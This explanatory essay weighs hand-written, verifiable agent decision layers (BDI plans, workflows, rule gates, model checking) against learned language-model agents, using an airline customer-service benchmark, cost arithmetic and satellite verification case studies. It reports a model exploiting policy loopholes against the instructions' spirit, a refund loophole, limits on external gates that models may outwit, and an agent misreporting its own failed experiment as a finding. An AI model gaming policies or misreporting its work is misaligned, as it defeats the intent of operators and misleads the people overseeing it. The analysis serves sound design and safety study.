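# Can verifiable, hand-written decision layers stay competitive with open-ended learned agents?

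## Written decision layers and learned agents: what is being compared

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions that serve some goal. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) traces a classic definition to 1995 and complains that the new vocabulary of "agentic AI" mostly renames it. People program the facts, goals and plans of older agents explicitly, while in newer agents a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, picks the next step. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. They note that developers can trace every step of a rule-based system, but that it fails on questions its rules don't cover. A language model can handle far more questions, but developers can't trace how it chooses its answers.

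An *authored decision layer* is the part of an agent where people have written explicit plans or rules for what the agent may or must do. A *learned agent* chooses its actions using a trained model. The authored layer can be the entire decision-maker or a thin check around a learned agent. People who argue about whether written layers have a future often have different forms in mind, so it helps to see both applied to the same task.

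### One airline desk, built four ways

The job comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test for customer-service agents built around simulated companies. One company is an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in its database. The agent has twelve tools (functions it can call), six that read the database and six that change it.

Under the airline's cancellation policy, the agent must get the customer's user ID, the reservation number and a reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent hands the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. Before changing anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The booking system doesn't enforce any of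 the cancellation rules, so a cancel call goes through even when the rules forbid it. The policy includes a warning about this.

Two invented customers, Ana and Tom, each ask an airline to cancel a booking. Ana booked an economy seat last night and wants to cancel because her plans have changed. Tom bought a basic economy ticket three weeks ago, without insurance. After a death in his family, he asks to cancel and fly two days later instead, paying extra if he has to. The airline has rules for cancelling and rules for changing flights (basic economy flights can't be changed), but nobody considered a case like Tom's when writing them.

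**A BDI agent.** BDI stands for belief, desire, intention. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described the design when a BDI system for sequencing incoming aircraft was on trial at Sydney airport. The psychological words name data structures. Beliefs are stored information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are objectives, which most programmers now call goals. Intentions are the courses of action to which the agent has committed itself. The know-how sits in a *plan library*, a set of written plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event that makes it relevant), a context (a condition that must hold before it can start) and a body (the steps). A cancellation library for this airline might look like this:

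```
+!cancel(R) : flown(R)                        <- transfer_to_human.
+!cancel(R) : booked_last_24h(R)              <- !get_yes(R); cancel_booking(R).
+!cancel(R) : airline_cancelled(R)            <- !get_yes(R); cancel_booking(R).
+!cancel(R) : business(R)                     <- !get_yes(R); cancel_booking(R).
+!cancel(R) : insured(R) & covered_reason(R)  <- !get_yes(R); cancel_booking(R).
+!cancel(R) : true                            <- refuse(R).
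```

`+!cancel(R)` means "the agent has just acquired the goal of cancelling reservation R". The context comes after the colon, and the steps come after the arrow. We assume the interpreter takes the first plan that applies.

The program that runs the plans repeats a loop, which *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) sets out as an algorithm. The program compares what it perceives with its beliefs and turns each difference into an event. It picks an event, collects the plans whose trigger matches it, discards those whose context is false, and commits to one of the rest. Then it carries out the next step of one of its intentions and starts over.

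Ana's reservation matches the second line, so the agent asks her to confirm and then cancels it. It would do the same for any other reservation that matched that line. Tom's matches only the last line, so the agent refuses his request. Without that line, no plan would apply and the goal would fail. In *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues' main criticism of plan libraries is that the agent has only the plans its designer supplied and copes badly with whatever the designer didn't foresee. Customers also type sentences, while the library needs `cancel(R)`, so a form with boxes to tick or a language model has to translate the request, and that translation can be wrong even if the plans are written carefully.

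In a **workflow**, the written part is the order of the steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines workflows as systems that run language models and tools "through predefined code paths". For the airline, a model step might pull the reservation number and the reason out of the customer's message. Ordinary code then looks up the record and tests the four conditions, another model step drafts the reply, and code cancels the reservation once the customer has said yes. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the general structure as a fixed graph with unpredictable components at some nodes.

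Ana gets her cancellation. The model step classifies Tom's message as "cancel" or "change", and either branch ends in a politer refusal than the BDI agent's. The model might misclassify a bereavement as a health reason, but the code would still find no insurance on the record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with workflows and moving to free agents only when a task needs them, on the grounds that workflows are cheaper, more predictable and easier to test.

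**A free language-model agent** runs in a loop instead of following a fixed path. The model receives the policy as text, the conversation so far and a description of the tools, then produces either a message to the customer or a tool call. The surrounding software, known as the *harness*, runs the call, adds the result to the text, and invokes the model again until the job is finished or the agent reaches a turn limit. Ana would usually notice no difference, because the agent reads the reservation, checks the booking time, asks, and cancels. But the loop doesn't enforce that order. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* notes that when free-form prompting alone organises the work, the agent may repeat steps without making progress, skip a required step, or act before checking a precondition.

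People disagree about whether this build helps or causes trouble in a case like Tom's. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on this airline in 2025, the model met customers like him and found two unforeseen routes. In one, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In the other, it upgraded the customer out of basic economy and then changed the flights, since the policy allows upgrades from basic economy and flight changes in every other class. The correct answer in the benchmark was a refusal, so the model's answer was marked wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the upgrade route as insightful and legitimate. The system card for the same model calls the behaviour a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and advises against using the airline tasks to measure how well models follow policy. The behaviour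 stopped once the testers reworded the policy to rule out any route to a modification.

The policy as written allows an even shorter route. Customers can cancel any business-class booking and change the cabin on any unflown booking, so a customer who only wants a refund could pay to upgrade to business and then cancel immediately.

**The same agent behind a gate.** A *gate* is a deterministic check, outside the model, that allows or denies each proposed action before it runs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built one for this airline and two other simulated companies. The model chooses its actions as before, but the gate checks every tool call against written rules, the live database and a log of earlier events. The gate is *fail-closed*, meaning it denies the action if a record is missing or a rule can't be evaluated. The states and actions that a gate permits are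 its *envelope*.

The gate allows Ana's cancellation once she has confirmed it. If the model tries to cancel before then, the gate denies the call, and the model can ask her and try again. A customer whose booking is ineligible can't change the result by arguing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes airline test cases in which the customer relabels an accidental booking as a "change of plans", or just keeps insisting, and in both the answer still depends on the reservation record. So the gate blocks a direct cancellation of Tom's ticket, even if the model seems sympathetic in its written reasoning. But if the gate's rules match the policy, Tom can still upgrade from basic economy to economy and then change his flight to the later date. A rule could check the log and block a flight change after such an upgrade, but someone would have to anticipate the case and write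 the rule.

### What "verifiable" means

Formal verification checks whether a system satisfies a *specification*, a statement in formal logic of what it must or must not do. One method is model checking, in which a program explores every state the system can reach. The result is a proof only about the system as described, under stated assumptions.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) prove □B¬bad, where B is a belief operator. The formula says roughly that the agent never believes that something bad is happening. Ideally one would prove □¬bad, "at all future moments, nothing bad happens". Their proof shows that the agent never deliberately picks an option it believes is unsafe, but not that the option it picks is safe. They say plainly that the guarantees are about "the autonomous system's decisions, not about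 its external effects".

For the BDI airline agent, one could prove that it never cancels a booking unless its beliefs satisfy one of the four conditions. The proof would hold whatever the customer said, and even if the database had the wrong booking time. A proof for the gate covers less. It shows that executed calls obey the rules, regardless of what the model did beforehand. Sankar and colleagues make that guarantee conditional on the reviewed specification, on trusted inputs and on every consequential call passing through the gate. In a workflow, one can prove facts about the order of steps but not about what the model steps produce. For the free agent, there are test results but no comparable proof.

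The upgrade trick shows the other limit, since no proof can establish that a specification matches what its writers intended. An airline could verify every line of its policy, run it without a violation, and still refund tickets it meant to be non-refundable, because the specification itself was wrong.

### Four measures of "competitive"

Whether a written layer stays competitive with a learned agent depends on the criteria used to compare them. At least four criteria matter to anyone choosing an agent.

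Task success is the share of legitimate requests that the agent completes. The later comparisons mostly use *benign task success*, which is task success when nobody is attacking the agent. This may be harder to measure than it sounds. In Tom's case, the benchmark recorded a failure even though the customer was happy and the airline collected a fare difference.

Critics usually expect written agents to cost more to build and maintain than learned ones. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that even if a designer could write a plan for every conceivable situation, the resulting library would be very large. Bădică and colleagues say the slow manual work of extracting rules from experts held back the whole older tradition. But Rao and Georgeff report that replacing FORTRAN rules with BDI plans in an air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change a tactic from two months to less than a day.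 A gate also takes far less writing than a full decision-maker, because it describes only what is forbidden or required, not how to do the job. The policies of Sankar and colleagues for three companies and 43 tools came to 45 rules in 583 lines. Learned agents cost money too, mostly to run the model, and Anthropic's guide warns that open-ended agents cost more to run and can compound their errors.

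Losses from errors are the damage caused by wrong actions, such as issuing a refund that was not due or deleting a booking by mistake. Wrongful refusals are counted only under task success, to avoid counting them twice.

The last measure is permission to operate, meaning whether a regulator, an insurer or a large customer will let the agent run at all. This is a threshold, because an agent without permission earns nothing, however good it is. Dennis and colleagues expect that autonomous systems subject to certification may have to explain their choices after an accident or near miss, including what information they had and what they were trying to do. An agent with explicit beliefs and goals can produce that explanation directly. An unmanned aircraft will very likely have to provide one, though an airline chat desk may never need to.

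### A break-even case with invented numbers

Losses and task success trade off against each other, and a small calculation shows how. All the figures in it are made up.

Suppose a learned agent attempts every task. It earns *b* on each success, causes a loss *L* with probability *p*, and succeeds whenever it does no harm. On average it makes (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* per task. A written agent covers a share *c* of the tasks, never does harm, and earns nothing on the rest, so it makes *cb*. The written agent wins when

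*L* > (1 − *p* − *c*)*b* / *p*.

With *b* = $10, *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.6, the threshold loss is $3,990, and at that loss both agents make $6.00 a task. If a gate around the learned agent lowers its success rate by 2 percentage points and stops 90% of the harms, the gated agent makes 0.979 × $10 − 0.0001 × $3,990, or about $9.39 a task.

| Loss per harmful error | Learned agent | Written agent | Learned agent with gate |
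|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $9.89 | $6.00 | $9.78 |
| $1,000 | $8.99 | $6.00 | $9.69 |
| $3,990 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $9.39 |
| $50,000 | −$40.01 | $6.00 | $4.79 |

With these inputs, the gate is the best choice for any loss between about $222 and $37,900. Below that range, the harms it prevents don't justify the 2 points it gives up, and above it, even a tenth of the harms is too many. The table slightly understates the written agent's value because it gives no credit for the 40% of tasks the agent passes on. If human staff complete those at a profit of $4 each, the written agent makes $7.60 and its threshold against the ungated agent drops to $2,390. The table also leaves out building costs and permission, either of which could outweigh everything in it.

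People disagree less about *b* than about the other numbers and which way those are moving. Those who expect learned agents to win think *p* will fall, and at one harm in 10,000 tasks, the written agent's threshold would jump to $39,990. Those who expect AI to write the plans think *c* will rise, which would lower the threshold to $990 at 90% coverage. Estimating *p* takes many tests. It takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without harm to be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below one in 1,000, and the airline benchmark has only 50.

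The gate's two numbers are just as uncertain. Sankar and colleagues measured a drop in task success from 72.7% to 70.9% on τ²-bench, close to the 2 points invented for the example. Benign success fell from 53.1% to 12.5% under a much stricter, read-only policy on another benchmark. If the gate in the example lowered success by 40 points, the agent would make $5.59, less than either rival at the break-even loss. The 90% depends on how many dangerous actions people can describe in advance, and an upgrade followed by a cancellation would be in the other 10%.

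The loss, *L*, is hard to estimate for rare disasters, and the company running the agent may not pay all of it. If customers bear half of each loss, the written agent doesn't become the less costly option on the company's own books until the true loss reaches $7,980.

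## The case that learned agents will outcompete written layers

People who expect learned agents to win usually argue from the history of AI research. Their central text is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of research and argues as follows:

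1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more of it becomes available.
2. Building human knowledge into an agent always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge starts to hold back progress.
4. The breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which is to scale up search and learning.

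On this view, researchers should build in only general methods that let a system discover things, such as search and learning, and leave out what people have already discovered. Search means trying many possible courses of action and comparing the results. Learning means adjusting a model to fit data or rewards. Both keep improving with more computation, and hand-written rules don't.

Sutton argues that built-in knowledge holds back progress, which is a stronger claim than that it stops helping. Time spent building in knowledge is not spent on methods that use more computation, researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in, and the added knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research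 agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that had less built-in knowledge and used more computation.

A plan library is a very clear case of built-in knowledge. With the airline's six cancellation plans, the agent doesn't need to search, because a person has already worked out what to do. On this argument, the plans work well today but will lose to learned agents later, though the essay gives no date. An airline that recovers the cost of its plans in 18 months has little reason to care what happens in ten years. Cheaper computation also helps the people who verify written agents, because model checking is an exhaustive search, although the number of states to search can multiply with every variable in the program.

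It's also unclear whether language models are the kind of method Sutton had in mind in his 2019 essay. Raykar, in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, applies the lesson to software built on language models, but concedes that Sutton doesn't consider them its best example. Raykar treats the matter as a spectrum, on which language models sit further from hand-built knowledge than other general-purpose AI systems. Sutton's doubts got wide attention after a 2025 podcast interview. One reason for them may be that Sutton wanted agents that can discover as people can, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. These doubts offer little support for hand-written plans, because anything that replaces language models for that reason will presumably rely on human knowledge even less.

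### The long tail of requests

Plan libraries are especially vulnerable to competition from learned agents because people have to write them. Customers ask for a few things very often and many things rarely. Someone has to foresee each rare request, then write and test a plan for it, and each new plan serves fewer customers than the one before.

Suppose an airline's customers make 100,000 kinds of request, and the *n*th most common kind comes up 1/*n* as often as the most common. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. If every kind needs its own plan, and people write plans for the most common kinds first, the first *n* plans cover *H*(*n*)/*H*(100,000) of all requests, where *H*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*.

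| Plans written | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in plans adds 19 percentage points of coverage. The written agent in the break-even case covered 60% of its tasks. Matching that here would take about 800 plans, and reaching 90% would take about 30,000.

Learned agents need human labour too, but many users benefit from the same work. A developer trains one model for thousands of companies, and an airline may get wider coverage just by switching to the next model, while the airline's own plan library improves only when it pays someone to improve it.

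The calculation overstates the labour of writing plans in some ways. A plan with variables covers any number of reservations, and plans can call on one another, so a modest library can handle combinations that nobody listed. Some jobs also have few rare cases. The BDI system at Sydney airport, for instance, had to deal with far fewer kinds of event than a customer-service desk does. And if a language model could write the 30,000th plan correctly for a few cents, the labour would hardly matter.

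A gate avoids much of the problem because its rules depend on the tools more than on the requests. The airline's agent has only six tools that change the database, however unusual the customer's request. But the gate has its own, smaller tail of unexpected combinations of permitted actions, such as Tom's upgrade followed by a flight change.

### Written structure that goes out of date

Programmers who build agents have their own version of the bitter lesson. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a 2026 essay, argues that most of a harness exists to work around what earlier models couldn't do. In 2023, developers built elaborate systems to find documents and feed them to models that could read only a little text at once. In 2024, they built workflows because models couldn't reliably call tools in a loop. When a better model arrives, these workarounds limit what it can do. The essay predicts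 that teams that treat their harness as a permanent product will spend a year removing it.

One example is a program by the developer Lance Martin that writes research reports. In the first version, one model call split the request into sections, several workers researched and wrote them in parallel, and a final step joined them. This version used no tool calls because they were too unreliable. Martin later moved to a system of several agents but kept the parallel writing, and the sections didn't fit together. The reports improved once he moved all the writing into a single final step.

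Raykar describes the same change in coding assistants. Early ones cut a company's code into chunks and used a separate index to choose which chunks the model would see. Newer ones tell the model how to search and let it find the code itself. When OpenAI released its GPT-5 Codex model, it cut the instructions in its command-line coding tool from about 300 lines to about 100. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* borrows a rule that the AI researcher Hyung Won Chung gave for designing models: "add structure for the level of compute you have, then remove it".

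Not all instructions are getting shorter. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to what is reportedly the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is 950,000 characters, longer than most novels. That length is hard to reconcile with the idea that written material disappears as models improve, although a long prompt isn't a limit written in code, and a general assistant needs different instructions from a coding tool.

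The builders' argument is strongest against workflows, because their fixed order of steps is often a guess about what a model can't organise by itself, and that guess becomes outdated as models improve. Tools can become outdated too. Gregor Zunic of Browser Use, which builds software for agents that operate web browsers, has cut the harness to about 600 lines that the agent can edit. When the agent needs to upload a file and there is no function for that, the agent writes one.

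The argument is much weaker against gates. For agents that act on real systems, *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* recommends a short list of permitted tools, denial by default, approval for actions that change data, and a kill switch. It expects these limits to weaken, because every external limit has "a fixed cleverness budget" while models keep getting cleverer, and it argues that the lasting solution is to train bad behaviour out of the model. That may be right about limits that a model can outwit. But the airline didn't adopt its 24-hour cancellation rule to compensate for a weak model, so a smarter model doesn't make the rule obsolete.

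Raykar also sees uses for hand-written structure. Some of it does work that better training won't take over, such as retrying failed steps and making sure a job runs reliably. Simple steps like sorting records into categories don't need an agent. Where a model isn't good enough yet but may be soon, Raykar advises writing the structure anyway and making it easy to remove.

### Why autonomy pays

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues that agent AIs will beat tool AIs economically and will also become more intelligent. A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent AI also takes the action. Gwern is responding to a proposal by some people concerned about AI risk to build only tools.

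The economic argument for learned agents starts with speed. If a human checker accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, then even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process. So the better the software gets, the more the checker holds it back. Checkers also lose their skills when they rarely do the work themselves, and may introduce more errors than they catch. And most customers want the result, not advice on how to get it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* adds that developers may not be able to keep AIs as tools even if they try, because AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective.

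The delay in this argument, though, comes from human approval. A gate should be able to check a tool call against a few dozen rules in far less time than the model takes to produce the call. High-frequency trading firms run some of the most autonomous software in use, and they tightly restrict which actions it can take. Speed is therefore a strong argument against human approval but a weak one against a gate, unless the gate keeps sending cases to a human.

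Gwern's more surprising claim is that being an agent can make a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own actions can also choose which parts of its input to focus on, how much computation to use on a question, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. In statistics, for example, a trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always just answer questions, as a tool does, and it does better wherever acting helps.

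The same reasoning seems to count against gates. An ungated agent can refrain from anything a gate would have blocked, so it should do at least as well as a gated one if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof depends on that condition, which is reasonable for small, frequent errors but not for a harm that happens once in 1,000 tasks or less often, because the agent sees few examples and the company has to pay for every one.

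A gate also doesn't control most of the choices that are supposed to make agents more intelligent. The airline's gate can block a cancellation, but it doesn't affect what the model attends to, how long it reasons or which data its developer used. A plan library is at much greater risk of being outcompeted, because it fixes what the agent looks at and which steps it can consider.

Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure towards autonomy to persist.

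The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, and doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. But Barak objects that tools and agents will specialise more than compete. In Barak's view, the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict a fixed body of data, which involves no action. Barak estimated that about 99.9% of the training computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, went into this "intelligence forklift", and the rest went into a light adapter that made it a usable chatbot.

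If agents still work roughly that way, most of their intelligence sits in a model that only predicts, and people could write the part that decides what to do without giving up much. But there are two reasons to doubt that they do. A model that predicts human text also learns to imitate people pursuing goals, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could do this before anyone had trained it to act. Developers are also, according to Raykar, putting more computation into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching goals. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* points out that labs now do this training inside their own harness, so a model works less well through an interface it wasn't trained on. Barak's split between the forklift and the adapter is therefore probably less clean in 2026 than it was in 2023.

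### Two model economies

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the think tank RAND, puts numbers on the incentive. It compares two deliberately extreme futures. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do whole jobs, and their number grows with the stock of computing hardware. The two economies produce output *Y* as follows:

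Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α · (*A* · *L*_H)^(1−α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α · [*A* · (*L*_H + ω*L*_AI)]^(1−α)

Here *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *L*_H is the number of human workers and *L*_AI is the number of AI agents. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to capital. One agent is equivalent to ω human workers, where ω can range from 1 to 10. AI helps researchers improve technology in both worlds, but it adds researchers only in Agent World. Computing hardware gets 15% cheaper each year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 price.

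Sytsma ran the model from 2025 to 2045 many times, drawing uncertain values such as ω at random. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large. A steady lead of 3.8 points would make it only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and a steady lead of 2.6 points about 1.7 times, so a minority of runs with explosive growth probably account for much of the difference. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce.

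The report also estimates the cost of forgoing Agent World until 2045. To make up for the lost growth, benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much weight one gives to risk.

Part of the gap follows from the definitions because, as Sytsma points out, human population size limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The model also assumes that Agent World's safety problems are already solved and that the economy adapts without friction, so the results are an upper bound on the benefits.

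A gated agent belongs in Agent World, not Tool World, because companies can copy it as often as they like and run it without a human. The gate would lower ω, the number of human workers an agent is worth. If ω starts at five, the small drop in task success that Sankar and colleagues measured on τ²-bench would bring it down to about 4.9, which hardly matters in a model where ω runs from 1 to 10. A gate as strict as their read-only policy, which reduced benign task success by about three-quarters, would bring it down to about 1.2. So the RAND figures show a strong incentive for companies to let agents work without people, but little incentive to remove a gate that barely reduces task success.

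### How general learned agents are in late 2026

All these arguments assume that learned agents will keep getting better at a wide range of work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an agent's work on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, and no one wrote a plan for any of the projects. Mowshowitz takes the result as proof that Claude Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

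Fable 5.2 is also good at work outside its main training. On RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images, it beat most AI systems built specifically for robot control. Alex Albert, an Anthropic employee, predicted that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". The specialised systems are probably mostly learned as well, so the result is evidence for general models over narrow ones, but only weak evidence about written controllers.

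Models did less well on other tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two that top its index of benchmark results.

In an earlier round, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as 11 realistic tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because the score is the share of Epoch's requirements that a piece of work meets, and Epoch would reject or send back work that misses a third of them. In the same round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then reported those failures as an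 important finding about the systems it was testing. Agents did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Even at the record score on the Remote Labor Index, nearly 59% of projects fell short of a professional's work. But scores are rising steeply, and that trend matters more for the competition with written agents. Written agents also can't take over the work that learned agents fail at. No existing plan library can design a chart in Epoch's style or run a pilot experiment, so people do that work for now.

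Neither test measures how often agents do damage, which is *p* in the break-even case. A client can refuse a bad design, and the agent loses only the fee, but when an agent deletes the wrong booking, somebody has to pay for the loss. Rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index is therefore good evidence that coverage is growing but weak evidence that *p* is falling.

### How fast organisations change

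Even a much more capable agent has to be adopted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In one of their evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written.

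Slow adoption gives written layers more time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. But a hospital that isn't ready for a learned agent may keep its current staff and forms rather than buy a written one. The delay favours written agents only where the obstacle is a lack of evidence about how the agent decides. That may be the case for the unmanned aircraft that Dennis and colleagues expect will need certification.

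Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform so that useful technology gets through with less delay, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A regulator who took that view might accept a long record of safe operation instead of a proof. Written layers would then lose much of their advantage in getting permission to operate, even if nobody learned to verify a language model.

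## The case for a written and verified decision-maker

A regulator can learn from a long record of safe operation how often an agent goes wrong, but not why it makes its choices. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue that autonomous software differs from ordinary software because engineers need to know why it acts, as well as what it does and when. A neural network's reasons are often opaque, so Fisher and colleagues want a small written program to make all the high-level choices in a robot, satellite or aircraft, and they want a proof about that program.

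They propose to write only part of the system this way. Their design has hardware at the bottom, a control layer in the middle, which may contain neural networks, and a BDI agent on top. On an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot does the flying, and the agent gets involved only when the destination changes or something unexpected happens. Another component turns raw sensor values, such as a fuel pressure reading, into beliefs the agent can use, such as "this thruster is broken". Because these beliefs are yes-or-no, the agent has a limited number of possible states, and a computer can search them all.

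This division addresses part of the bitter lesson. Two of Sutton's examples, speech recognition and computer vision, would belong in the lower layers, where the design allows learning. But chess and Go involve choosing actions, so they remain evidence against writing the decision layer by hand.

Fisher and colleagues compare the agent to a human pilot. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe, and they rarely look further into the pilot's intentions. With a written agent, they can. One requirement looks like this:

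B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Here I means "the agent intends" and ◊ means "at some future moment". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it doesn't intend φ.

### Proving something about a search robot

Dennis and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated robot that looks for a survivor after an earthquake. The collapsed area is a grid of squares, and the robot detects a human only when they are in the same square.

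The first step is to write the agent, here in a BDI language called Gwendolen. These are three of the robot's plans, slightly simplified:

```
+!leave : at(X,Y) & human(X,Y)  <- +found.
+!leave : area_empty            <- +leave.
+found  : at(X,Y)               <- send(lifter, human(X,Y)); +leave.
```

In the body of a plan, `+found` adds a belief. As a trigger, it means the agent has just acquired that belief. The last plan also sends the location to a second robot, which lifts rubble. The plans left out here mark the current square as empty and move the robot to a square it hasn't checked.

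Next, someone lists everything the agent could perceive, which for this robot is whether or not it sees a human. The verifiers then write a stand-in for the world that delivers those percepts at random, without modeling rubble or cameras.

The third step is to state a property:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

At all times (□), if the robot believes it can leave, it either believes it has found the human or believes the area is empty.

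Finally, a model checker called AJPF runs the agent program itself, not a simplified model of it. Whenever the stand-in world makes a random choice, the checker follows one branch, then goes back and follows the other. If it finds a state that breaks the property, it returns the run that led there as a counterexample.

Dennis and colleagues used a three-by-three grid for some of their checks. If the robot visits the squares in a fixed order and gets one reading in each, there are ten possible runs, because it sees a human in one of the nine squares or in none. In nine runs it adds `found` and then `leave`. In the tenth it has marked every square empty, so `area_empty` is true and it adds `leave`. The property holds in all ten. If a programmer added a plan that let the robot leave when its battery was low, the checker would find a run in which the robot left without either belief.

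This is still a proof about the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot will actually find the survivor, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions: the sensors are right, the motors work, and the survivor stays in one place. Without the third, the proof fails, because the robot and the survivor might never be in the same square at the same time. One advantage of the method is that anyone can read these assumptions, which would otherwise be buried in a simulator's code.

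### The satellite case study

The robot was a teaching example, but Dennis and colleagues also checked satellite software that its programmers had written without verification in mind. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes and is visible to a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle many problems alone. Each satellite had to take up a position in a formation. It had thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines, and the agent controlling it was supposed to switch lines if one broke.

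Before running the model checker on a laptop, the team tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures, and on physical test satellites, which they pushed off course by hand. All three properties in this table assume that the satellite can calculate a route and follow it.

| Property | Faults allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
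| The same | One thruster, always repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The agent eventually believes it is holding its position, or believes a thruster is broken | Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The checker found gaps that the tests had missed. The agent had no plan for what to do if it received a report of another broken thruster after abandoning a manoeuvre, or if a thruster it had repaired broke again. The programmers added plans for both. Fisher and colleagues describe a further bug, in which a satellite was ordered to move elsewhere while it was recovering from a fault and then tried to go to two places at once. Exhaustive search is good at finding such combinations of ordinary events in an awkward order, which people have trouble imagining.

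The run times are less encouraging. Allowing three thrusters to fail multiplied the number of states by about 500. The team wanted to prove the stronger property, that the satellite recovers and holds its position, with all three thrusters able to fail, but the search became too large to finish in a reasonable time. They call the technique's slowness their most urgent problem. Computers have become faster since 2013, but this only partly helps because each added input multiplies the number of states.

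That matters less for small agents. The airline's cancellation plans depend on six yes-or-no conditions, which makes 64 combinations, so checking them should be easy. Checking a plan library for everything an airline's customers might ask would be much more work.

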